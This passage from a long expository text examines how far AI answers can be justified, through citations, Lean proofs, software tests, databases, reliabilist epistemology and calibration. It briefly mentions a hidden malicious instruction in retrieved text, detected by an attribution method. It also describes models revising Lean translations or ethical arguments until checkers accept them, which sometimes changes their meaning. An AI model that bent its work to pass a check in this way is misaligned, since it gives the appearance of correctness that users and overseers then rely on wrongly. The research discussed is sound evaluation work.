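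The test doesn't measure what share of citations are unfaithful. The model may have taken its answer from the article about Heath Ledger both times. Its switch to citing the cartoon shows that it places citations partly by matching words, which is a bad way to choose them, but doesn't show that it answered from memory. And a model that always answered from memory, then carefully cited the best passage, would pass the test every time. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the altered passage does contain the words after the change, so a model that cites it might only be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

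### Removing parts of the input

A more direct test is to take a source away and see whether the model would still give the same answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite*, do this with single sentences. Their method makes 32 or more copies of the retrieved text and deletes about half of the sentences from each copy at random. For every copy, it calculates the probability p that the model would give its original answer. It then looks for the weights that best fit

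ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …,

where v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is still there and 0 if it is gone, and so on for the others. Each weight w is that sentence's score, and b is a constant. Suppose the probability of "no" is 0.9 whenever the NHS warning is in the input and 0.5 whenever it isn't. The left side is then about 2.2 with the warning and 0 without it, so the warning scores 2.2.

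Thirty-two copies can be enough for a long text because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one question-answering test, 95% of the statements had at most six sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

One ContextCite example shows how a source can cause a statement without supporting it. Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article on the climate of Antarctica and asked what the weather is like there in January. It answered that January temperatures at McMurdo Station range from −26 °C to −3 °C. ContextCite traced the answer mainly to two sentences, one of which gives the station's monthly averages as −26 °C in August and −3 °C in January. The model had turned a range over the year into a range for one month. A search for a supporting source would have found none, but a reader who saw the sentence with the monthly averages could spot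 the mistake at once.

To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted random sets of sentences and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. ContextCite did better than methods based on similar wording or on the model's attention. The rank correlations between predicted and real effects included 0.84, 0.94 and 0.99 in randomly chosen examples with 256 copies each. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

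Repetition is a problem for ContextCite, as it is when researchers remove one training document at a time. Its formula adds up separate effects, so if five pages warn against ibuprofen, it can misestimate the effects of all five. ContextCite can also miss indirect support. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the sentence before it, so the page with the birth date may get no credit for the age. Using ContextCite also takes at least 32 times as much computation as generating the answer.

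A page can be an excellent reason for an answer and still get a low score. For example, the NHS warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin might score close to zero if the model had already learned in training that the combination is risky.

### Prompt or memory

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to detect from a model's internal states whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights. To get examples in which they knew the answer's source, they built a collection called AttriWiki from Wikipedia passages. They first tested whether the model could supply a name from each passage without being given the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the text, so that the model could complete the passage only from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to take it from the text.

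They then trained a probe to tell the two kinds of example apart and scored it with macro-F1, which averages performance over the two kinds and equals 1 for a perfect probe. The best probes scored between 0.95 and 0.96 on new passages, depending on the model. Programs given only the text scored no more than 0.68, so the probes were using more than the wording. A simple version of the probe was also right 94% to 99.9% of the time on two other sets of questions, without further training.

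In all of these examples, only one source was available, but a retrieval system usually fetches passages on subjects the model has already learned something about. Boer and colleagues made the task harder by giving the models questions they could answer from memory, along with an unrelated passage that happened to contain the answer's words. The simple probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex one fell to 0.54, close to guessing. When both the passage and the model's memory were enough to answer a question, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage. That may be right, but nobody can check it because there is no independent record of which source the models used.

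Models made more mistakes when they used the wrong source. Errors rose by up to about 70% when a model relied on an irrelevant passage instead of a fact in its memory, and by about 30% when it relied on memory even though the passage had the answer. But models also made mistakes when they used the right source.

Boer and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and they trained the probes only on answers that were names. Every new model needs its own probe. The probe also can't show which passage an answer came from, and the pharmacy couldn't use it on a chatbot whose developer keeps the internal states private.

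Another approach is to train models to cite their own memory. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model either quote a retrieved document or write down what it remembers with a confidence score. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. It quotes a document that places the signing in the Netherlands, then adds from memory, with a confidence of 0.8, that the Dutch capital is Amsterdam. A reader would know which part of the answer they could look up and which part still needed a source. But the label "from memory" is the model's own claim about itself, so someone would have to test whether it is true.

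### What the reader gets from an unfaithful citation

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answered the ibuprofen question from memory and attached the NHS page afterwards. The citation is correct but unfaithful. If the patient reads the warning on the page, he has the same reason to accept the answer as someone who found the page without a chatbot. Similarly, a judge who read the proof that Lehrer's lawyer found could be justified in believing the client innocent, even though the lawyer relied on the cards.

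The patient has to read for meaning. Khan and Bhuyan point out that anyone who opened the altered cartoon summary would find the answer's own words there and might be reassured.

A correct citation can also mislead because of how the system found it. Some systems, like RARR, answer first and then look for a source. *Citation* (Huang and Chang, 2023) calls this post-hoc citation. Suppose ten pages discuss a herbal remedy. Nine warn against taking it with warfarin, while the tenth, from a company that sells it, recommends the combination. If the model has already said that the remedy is safe to take with warfarin, a search for a page that agrees will find the seller's. The patient opens the link and finds support for the answer, but never sees the nine warnings against it. A system that searches before answering can also choose the wrong page, but its search doesn't start from the conclusion.

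For a reader who doesn't open the link, a citation is only a sign that support probably exists. How reliable that sign is depends on the system. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, the cited page supported the claim about three-quarters of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and less than two-fifths of the time for GPT-5 Mini. Both models' links nearly always worked and usually led to pages on the right topic, so a reader who only glanced at the links could hardly have told the two apart. A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, so these figures aren't error rates for the answers. But someone who accepts an answer because it has citations is relying on the system's record of citing accurately, which most readers don't know.

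Faithfulness matters more to the pharmacy than to the patient. If the NHS changed its advice about a drug, a chatbot that relied on the retrieved page would give customers the new advice, but one that answered from memory might repeat the old advice while citing the new page.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline had no such rule, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable for the mistake. Boer and colleagues argue that if the airline had known where the chatbot's answer came from, it could have checked the answer against its official policy.

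### When the source is wrong

Reading the cited page can show that it supports the answer, but the page may be wrong. For example, the handbook with the misprint about vitamin K would support the claim that warfarin and ibuprofen act in the same way. Huang and Chang add that sources go out of date, that a citation can make misinformation seem authoritative, and that a system may favour certain kinds of source.

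Citation recall and precision don't detect any of this. An answer that accurately repeated the remedy seller's page, with a citation after every sentence, would score 100% on both. Faithfulness to sources doesn't help either, and can do harm, because a faithful model will copy the handbook's misprint when it might have got the explanation right from memory.

A language model may also have written the page. Suppose the seller had a model write an article about the remedy, and the pharmacy's chatbot cites it. If both models learned the same mistake from the same text, the article adds almost no evidence. The patient can't easily tell this from the article, which may be as fluent as the NHS page and have its own citations. He would have to follow those citations until he reached something that didn't come from a model, such as a clinical trial or an organization that takes responsibility for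 its advice.

The pharmacy could spare him some of this work by limiting the search to sources it has chosen, such as official guidance or a maintained database of drug interactions. This would exclude the seller's page. But if a customer asked about a remedy those sources didn't cover, the chatbot would have to say it had found nothing useful or answer from memory.

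## What do proofs, tests and databases justify?

Someone who opens a cited page still has to judge whether it supports the answer. In some subjects, a program can check the answer instead. Proof assistants check mathematical arguments, tests check code, and databases can confirm simple facts, such as which country a city is in.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. The unsigned notebook contained a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. To check it in Lean, someone first has to write the statement formally, roughly like this:

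for all natural numbers m and n, Odd(m) → Odd(n) → Even(m + n).

Each word has an exact definition. Odd(m) means there is a number a for which m = 2a + 1, and Even(k) means there is a number r for which k = r + r.

The proof is an object called a proof term. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Here the function receives m and n with proofs that both are odd, which supply numbers a and b such that m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. It must return a number r and a proof that m + n = r + r. The notebook's proof returns a + b + 1 and the algebra showing that (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) is twice that number.

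A small program called the kernel then checks that every part of the term fits the next and that the whole term proves the formal statement. If the term returned a + b instead of a + b + 1, the equation would fail and the kernel would reject it.

People and models usually write commands, called tactics, that run other programs to build the proof term. Those programs may have bugs, but the kernel checks the term they produce. The kernel's result is also the same whether a model copied the term from a textbook or found it after a thousand failed attempts. Even if Lehrer's lawyer believed a theorem only because of his cards, other people could rely on his formal proof of it.

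Proof assistants can now handle very long arguments. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code, and that experts concluded the formalization worked. A startup, Axiom Math, later formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. The company says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers in the process.

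A reader still has to trust the kernel, the definitions and the axioms, which are the statements Lean accepts without proof. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets a user leave a gap in a proof. Before relying on a proof, a reader should check that it contains no "sorry" and that nobody has added an axiom that assumes the conclusion.

### When the formal statement misses the meaning

Lean also proves that 2 − 3 = 0. By default, it treats 2 and 3 as natural numbers, which can't be negative, and its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. The proof is correct, but someone who read the result as ordinary arithmetic would believe something false. If the user specified integers, Lean would reject the statement and accept 2 − 3 = −1. The check justifies the formal statement, which may not be the claim someone meant.

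In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' translations into Lean miss the original meaning. They asked models to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks, without proving them. A translation "compiled" if it was well formed in Lean. Two language models then scored it against the original, and the researchers accepted it if both scores were at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample from another system, this method agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

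One of the faulty translations resembled the subtraction example. According to the textbook, any nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines their inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore met every condition in the translation, although it doesn't contain the identity. The three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2, so people can miss such errors too.

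The translation was false, so nobody could have proved it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a more dangerous error. Its example is the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One plausible Lean version is faithful. Another is false because it doesn't exclude the empty set, and a third is trivially true because choosing the same point twice satisfies it. If a model proved the third version, the kernel would accept the proof, even though it wouldn't establish the original theorem.

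The table shows how four systems did on the 227 statements. The last column counts translations that compiled, failed the comparison, and turned out on review to be wrong.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Wrong on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 198 | 131 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 3 |

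The most useful tool was feedback from Lean, including its error messages. With this feedback alone, GPT-5.2 produced 203 translations that compiled instead of 54, but the number that compiled but failed the comparison rose from 9 to 76. The model could revise a translation until the errors disappeared, and these revisions sometimes changed its meaning.

The two newer models did much better, although their true error rates may be higher than those in the table. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and the models may have trained on the textbooks, which are public. For GPT-5.2 with tools, people reviewed the rejected translations, but models reviewed the other rejections, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own.

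Most of the newer models' rejections came from the judge's mistakes or from faulty textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a formula. Suppose a share e of translations are wrong, and the judge rejects a share f of the good ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If f and m are both 10%, this comes to 79% when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are wrong. As models improve, a translation rejected by the same judge is less likely to be wrong.

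### A proved theorem and an unchecked paper

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model found the right factors and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted a proof might have concluded that the written one was sound.

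*LeanSide* (2026) reports the same problem in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it was less reliable on the steps that most needed checking. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, and the step wouldn't compile until the system corrected the slip.

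In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It released a paper and a Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof justifies the theorem, but mathematicians still have to check the paper before relying on its intermediate results.

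Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. But this result concerns the worst case, and a problem that is unsolvable in general can still be easy in most of the cases people meet. The newer models' results on textbook statements suggest that translation may be such a problem.

Formalization can also reveal errors in a written argument, if someone compares the two. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how its author had GPT-5.6 Sol formalize the paper over eight days. This exposed gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But the project's comparison of the Lean version with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that didn't follow from those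 in the paper.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

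Reports differ on how many of the results have Lean proofs. Quanta Magazine says about a third. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, says about 42% of the main results. The two reports may count different things, or the share may have grown, since Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI planned to add more formalizations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, about half of the results were released without full verification.

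OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that results without a formal proof may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts the day after their release. The mistake invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Nobody could have checked all 722 manuscripts in a day, so the low rate of withdrawals is little evidence of how many errors remain.

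According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central mathematical problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

OpenAI had also published ten results with Lean proofs in August, and said it took responsibility for their correctness. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of those results and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result. But one reviewer recommended major revision of a chapter because its written analysis was too compressed for readers to verify independently, even with a Lean proof of the result.

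A Lean proof supports the theorem as stated in Lean. People have to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper, and they need other evidence to judge whether the result is as new and important as a company's advertising implies.

Human checking involves translation too. In an early audit of another chapter, software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar over a symbol, which turned a formula about the probability of failure into one about the probability of success. The auditors made a plausible objection to the altered formula and withdrew it after looking at the original.

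### Tests for computer programs

Programmers normally check code with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing shows that the program works on those inputs and gives some reason to expect it to work on similar ones. The program that checks only whether a number has 2, 3 or 5 as a smaller divisor would pass 47 tests, one for every number from 2 to 48, but wrongly classify 49 as prime.

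Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model tries to fix each problem, and its fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Suppose a user requests an error for negative numbers. If the test requires an exact error message that the request didn't mention, a correct fix with a different message will fail.

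Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark. We can't apply the 59.4% figure to the other 362 problems, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure. Something similar happened with the translations into Lean. As models get better at fixing software, a larger share of their remaining failures is likely to come from faulty tests.

The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes the benchmark a worse measure of skill. But if a fix passes good tests, the user has as much reason to install it whether the model reproduced it from training data or worked it out.

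A formal proof can cover every input. For example, someone could prove in Lean that a program answers "prime" exactly when a number is prime, which no finite set of tests could establish. But the proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Prime numbers have an exact definition, but the pharmacy has no comparable definition of a helpful chatbot. A specification can also be incomplete. A programmer might prove that the chatbot warns customers about every dangerous drug combination on a list, but the list might leave out warfarin and ibuprofen.

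### Checking facts against a database

Databases can check claims that fit a fixed form. A knowledge graph, for instance, stores facts as links between things, such as a link recording that Dallas is in Texas. To check an answer, a program has to pick out the claim, match its words to entries in the database, and look for the link. It can go wrong at any of these steps. For example, if it can't match the brand name Advil to ibuprofen, it won't find the link between ibuprofen and warfarin.

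The database may also be incomplete. The answer key that Chang and colleagues used listed Ricky Gervais only as a comedian, so "actor" was marked wrong. Training passages stated about 454 of the 1,592 answers marked wrong. If half of those 454 were correct, one in seven of the 1,592 was marked wrong by mistake.

A missing entry is hard to interpret without knowing how complete the database is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs of medicines are dangerous together, and a database lists 80 of those 100. Of the 920 unlisted pairs, 20 are dangerous, or about 2%. If the database lists only 40 of the dangerous pairs, 60 of the 960 unlisted pairs are dangerous, or about 6%. A chatbot that treated every unlisted pair as safe would give the same answer in both cases. To find out which case it was in, the pharmacy would need to compare the database with a more complete source.

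Even a correct database entry may not be enough to decide what to do. A database could confirm that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, but NHS advice allows a doctor to make exceptions depending on the patient. If the database stores only "interacts" or "doesn't interact", the chatbot can't use it to determine when an exception is reasonable.

### Who checks the checker?

A sceptic could say that these checks only postpone the question of whether an answer is right, because we now have to ask whether the checker works, whether the translation kept the meaning, and whether the specification states the right requirements. If we used another program to answer those questions, we would have to ask the same about that program.

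But these questions can be much easier than the original one. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes runs to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that it has now passed formal verification. The formal statement needs only a few familiar definitions, so a reader can check that it matches the theorem, and can trust the same kernel that checks every other Lean proof. The formal statement of the Navier–Stokes result depends on more difficult definitions, so fewer people could judge whether it is right, but they would still have far less to read than the whole proof.

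A check therefore helps more when people can state clearly what they want and recognise it. They often can in mathematics, arithmetic, games with fixed rules and many programming tasks. Databases work well for facts that someone records in a standard form, such as capital cities or the ingredients of a medicine.

Much of medicine doesn't fit this pattern. If a label allows 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, a program can confirm that 200 milligrams is within the limit for a 20-kilogram child. But whether she should take the drug may depend on an uncertain diagnosis and on how her parents weigh the side effects. Policy is similar. A program can add up the costs and expected revenue of a new tax on sugary drinks, but there is no agreed specification for weighing children's health against the freedom to buy them.

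Researchers have nevertheless used proof assistants on ethical arguments. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) tested two older models on 103 examples, many from medical ethics. In one, a patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The explanation is that the doctor ought to treat him because his confusion undercuts his refusal as a reason not to. A model translates the argument into formal logic, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model revises the explanation and tries again.

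The result depended partly on the choice of logic. In ordinary first-order logic, "you are obliged to do it" doesn't imply "you are permitted to do it" without an extra axiom, while a logic designed for obligations has that rule built in. The best combination of model and logic produced valid explanations for 77.7% of the examples.

"Valid" here means only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The prover can't determine how confused a patient must be before a doctor may override his refusal. Revising a failed argument until it passes can also make a bad reason look better. Suppose the model that advised the nurse to report her mistake added the premise that nurses ought to report mistakes whenever a patient might otherwise sue. Together with the fact that this patient might sue, that premise would make the argument valid, so the prover would accept it, even though the reason would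 be no better than before.

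## Can a good track record justify an answer nobody can explain?

The pharmacy can count how often its chatbot is right, even though no proof assistant can check most answers about medicines. Suppose its pharmacists grade the chatbot's answers to 1,000 questions about combining drugs and find that 950 are correct, but can't explain how the chatbot reached any of its answers. A customer who accepts the next answer without checking it is relying on that record.

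### Reliable processes

Reliabilism offers the most direct defence of this customer. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. A child who sees a dog can be justified in believing it is there without knowing anything about how eyes work. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) lists the theory's explanation of the connection between justification and truth as one of its advantages.

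One success doesn't make a process reliable. Durán and Formanek quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, you will probably get another tomorrow. An unreliable machine might make one good cup by luck, but you would have little reason to expect another.

For Goldman, the chatbot's reliability justifies the customer's belief, and the track record is only evidence of that reliability. The customer could therefore be justified even if nobody had tested the chatbot. Anyone who thinks Norman, the reliable clairvoyant, had no justification for his belief about the President will find this too permissive.

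In 2018, Durán and Formanek proposed a stricter version of reliabilism for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. Large simulations are "epistemically opaque", a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Schmidt and Blatt explain that a process is opaque to people who don't know every part of it that matters for knowledge. Nobody could follow every step of a simulated epidemic, but Durán and Formanek think researchers can still be justified in believing the result if the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman, they expect researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish its reliability. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

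They describe four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which check that the program correctly solves its mathematical model and that the results match measurements of the real world;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share;
- a history of successes and failures with the techniques used to build the simulation;
- the knowledge of experts, who choose its assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible.

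Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into groups connected by travel. The predicted peak times were close, although 5% to 10% more of the population caught flu in the simulation with groups. The similar timing is some reason to believe the predicted peak doesn't depend on the peculiarities of either model.

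This evidence is harder to get for a chatbot. A flu simulation has to solve known equations, but no equation gives the right answer to every question about medicines, so there is little to verify. Agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence of robustness if both learned from copies of the same page. Durán later extended computational reliabilism to machine learning and included performance metrics among the indicators of reliability. For the pharmacy, that mostly means testing the chatbot and recording the results.

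### 95% or 60%?

Suppose 50 of the pharmacy's 1,000 questions were about rare interactions, and the chatbot got only 30 of those right. It got 920 of the other 950 right, or nearly 97%. If a customer asks about a rare interaction, is the answer 95% or 60% reliable?

Both figures describe a process that produced the answer. This is an instance of the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman raise against Goldman's theory in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. The events that lead to a belief happen only once, so to calculate a success rate we have to group them with similar events. PhilPapers' summary, also titled *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, gives the example of someone who believes that he is looking at a computer. We could describe his process as using his eyes, using them in favourable conditions, or using them in favourable conditions at that exact place and time.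 If the group is so narrow that it contains only one belief, its success rate will be either 0% or 100%, and every true belief will count as justified.

Olsson notes that Conee and Feldman call reliabilism "radically incomplete" unless it has a principled way to choose the group. Common sense might choose "answering questions about drug combinations", which gives 95%. A scientist who found that the chatbot recalls well-documented interactions and guesses at the rest would count two processes. The choice could also depend on the purpose of the question.

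The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. Which one matters depends on the purpose. The pharmacy needs the global figure to decide whether to offer the chatbot at all, but that figure depends on what customers ask. If half the questions at a specialist clinic were about rare interactions, the same chatbot would be right only about 78% of the time there.

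The customer asking about the rare interaction should use the 60% figure. Once she knows what kind of question she is asking, the 95% figure gives her no good reason to trust the answer, because it comes mostly from easier questions. If the questions all had yes-or-no answers, someone tossing a coin would get at least 30 out of 50 right about one time in ten.

But a narrower group isn't always better, because it contains fewer cases. With only 50 questions, the chatbot's true success rate on rare interactions could easily be from about 46% to 72%. If ten of those questions were about herbal remedies and it got four right, its true rate on them could be from about 17% to 69%. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest group that has enough cases to measure and whose success rate probably differs from the broader group's. This rule works well for making decisions, but it depends on what evidence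 people have. Goldman wanted justification not to depend on that, so the rule doesn't solve the problem for his theory.

### Stated confidence

The chatbot could help by stating how confident it is in each answer. If it is well calibrated, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence will be right. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and calculating

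expected calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where N is the total number of answers and nᵦ is the number in group b. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 540 of them right, then gives 400 with 70% confidence and gets 240 right. It is perfectly calibrated on the 600 answers but ten percentage points too confident on the other 400. The error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, or four percentage points.

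Good calibration on average can still hide the problem with rare interactions. If the pharmacy's chatbot assigned 95% confidence to every answer, its calibration error over the 1,000 questions would be zero, but its confidence would be 35 points too high for rare interactions. It would be much more useful if it assigned 97% confidence to answers about ordinary questions and 60% to answers about rare ones. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference. Over the 1,000 answers, it would fall from about 0.048 to about 0.041.

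Models don't yet state their confidence dependably. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, cite earlier studies in which a model's stated confidence helped predict whether its answer was right, and was sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities. But models were often overconfident, and the results varied with the model, the task and how researchers asked. The studies date from 2022 to 2024, so their figures may not apply to current models.

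Vardi and Sedoc also asked newer models for their confidence. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets for a venue with 1,000. Llama-3.3-70b and GPT-5.4 mini both chose an option with 100% confidence, but each gave the other answer at least once when asked again. A model that sometimes gives opposite answers can't always be right, so 100% was too high whichever answer is better. Most of their questions have no agreed answer to compare with the model's, so their results can't show how often a model is right when its stated confidence is 95%.

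### Testing a single recommendation

Vardi and Sedoc test whether a model keeps its recommendation when they change the question, rather than asking it how sure it is. Suppose a model, asked whether someone on warfarin should take or avoid ibuprofen, says to avoid it. The table shows how their four tiers of tests would apply.

| Tier | What changes | Example | Grade if the recommendation changes |
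|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ask the same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| 1 | Only the wording | Ask which option is worse | No Warrant |
| 2 | The situation becomes more specific | A doctor has approved a short course | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The situation becomes broader or different | The patient takes another blood thinner | Basic Warrant |

The grade depends on the lowest tier at which the recommendation changes. A recommendation that never changes gets Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc call the record of these results a reliance certificate. In this example, a sensible model would presumably change its answer at tier 2 and get only Conditional Warrant. That grade is right because the NHS leaves room for a doctor's decision.

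Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions from 22 topics, with variations written by Claude Haiku 4.5. About 21 people also answered each question without seeing the models' answers. Vardi and Sedoc expected people to agree more on questions with higher grades, because people should agree on a recommendation that holds in many situations even if they imagine different ones. The table shows how many questions got the lowest and highest grades, and the rank correlations between the grades and two other measures.

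| Model | No Warrant | Strong Warrant | Correlation with human agreement | Correlation with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 36 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 31 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 39 | 32 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 81 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The grades and stated confidence measure different things. Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence in its answer about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn was only 45%, but the answer never changed.

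Vardi and Sedoc also checked the tests. They showed 18 people 24 pairs of original and altered questions, and a majority agreed with the intended tier for 23 pairs. They also tried 40 other questions for which the researchers or outside experts had set the right grades in advance. For all six models tested, the average grade never fell as the expected grade rose, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the expected grade exactly 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 30%, compared with 25% by chance.

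### Stable errors

A stable answer is more likely to be right only if right answers tend to be more stable than wrong ones. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones pass every stability test. Then 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones are stable, so about 86% of the stable answers are right, compared with 80% of all answers. If wrong answers were as stable as right ones, the share of stable answers that are right would also be 80%.

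Some errors could be very stable. For example, the pharmacy's chatbot might have learned to warn against a painkiller only if its name ends in "-profen". It would be right about ibuprofen, ketoprofen, flurbiprofen and paracetamol, but it would tell people on warfarin that they could take naproxen, an anti-inflammatory that also raises the risk of bleeding. If it gave this answer however the pharmacy worded the question, and also for older patients and people on other blood thinners, the wrong answer would get Strong Warrant.

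Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could get Strong Warrant for everything. They base the grades partly on Keith DeRose's idea that a belief is in a stronger position if it still matches the truth in situations further from the actual one. But their tests measure how far the answer stays the same, and a wrong answer can stay the same without matching the truth. They also mention Robert Nozick, who asked whether a person would stop believing something if it were false. The pharmacy could run a test closer to Nozick's by adding a fact that should reverse the answer, such as that the patient stopped taking warfarin a year ago.

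The best evidence that stable answers are more likely to be true comes from the 40 questions with grades set in advance. For 30 of them, experts had also chosen the better option, and every model agreed with the experts whenever its answer was graded above No Warrant. But even a model with no errors in 30 questions could have a true error rate of nearly 10%. The questions may also have left out the kind on which models tend to repeat the same mistake.

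The correlations with human agreement are weaker evidence, because people and models can make the same mistake. People can also disagree when the answer is clear. For example, they split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

The certificate is more useful for finding reasons for doubt. If a model changes its answer when someone merely rewords the question, its first answer gives little reason to choose the option it favored. This doesn't always mean the model is unreliable, since the two options may be about equally good.

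### Reasons without explanations

So far, the case for trusting an unexplained answer has depended on the process that produced it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that we should instead ask for reasons that support the decision, which it calls normative reasons. A justification needs only these, while an explanation should give the motivating reasons behind the decision. The paper concludes that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

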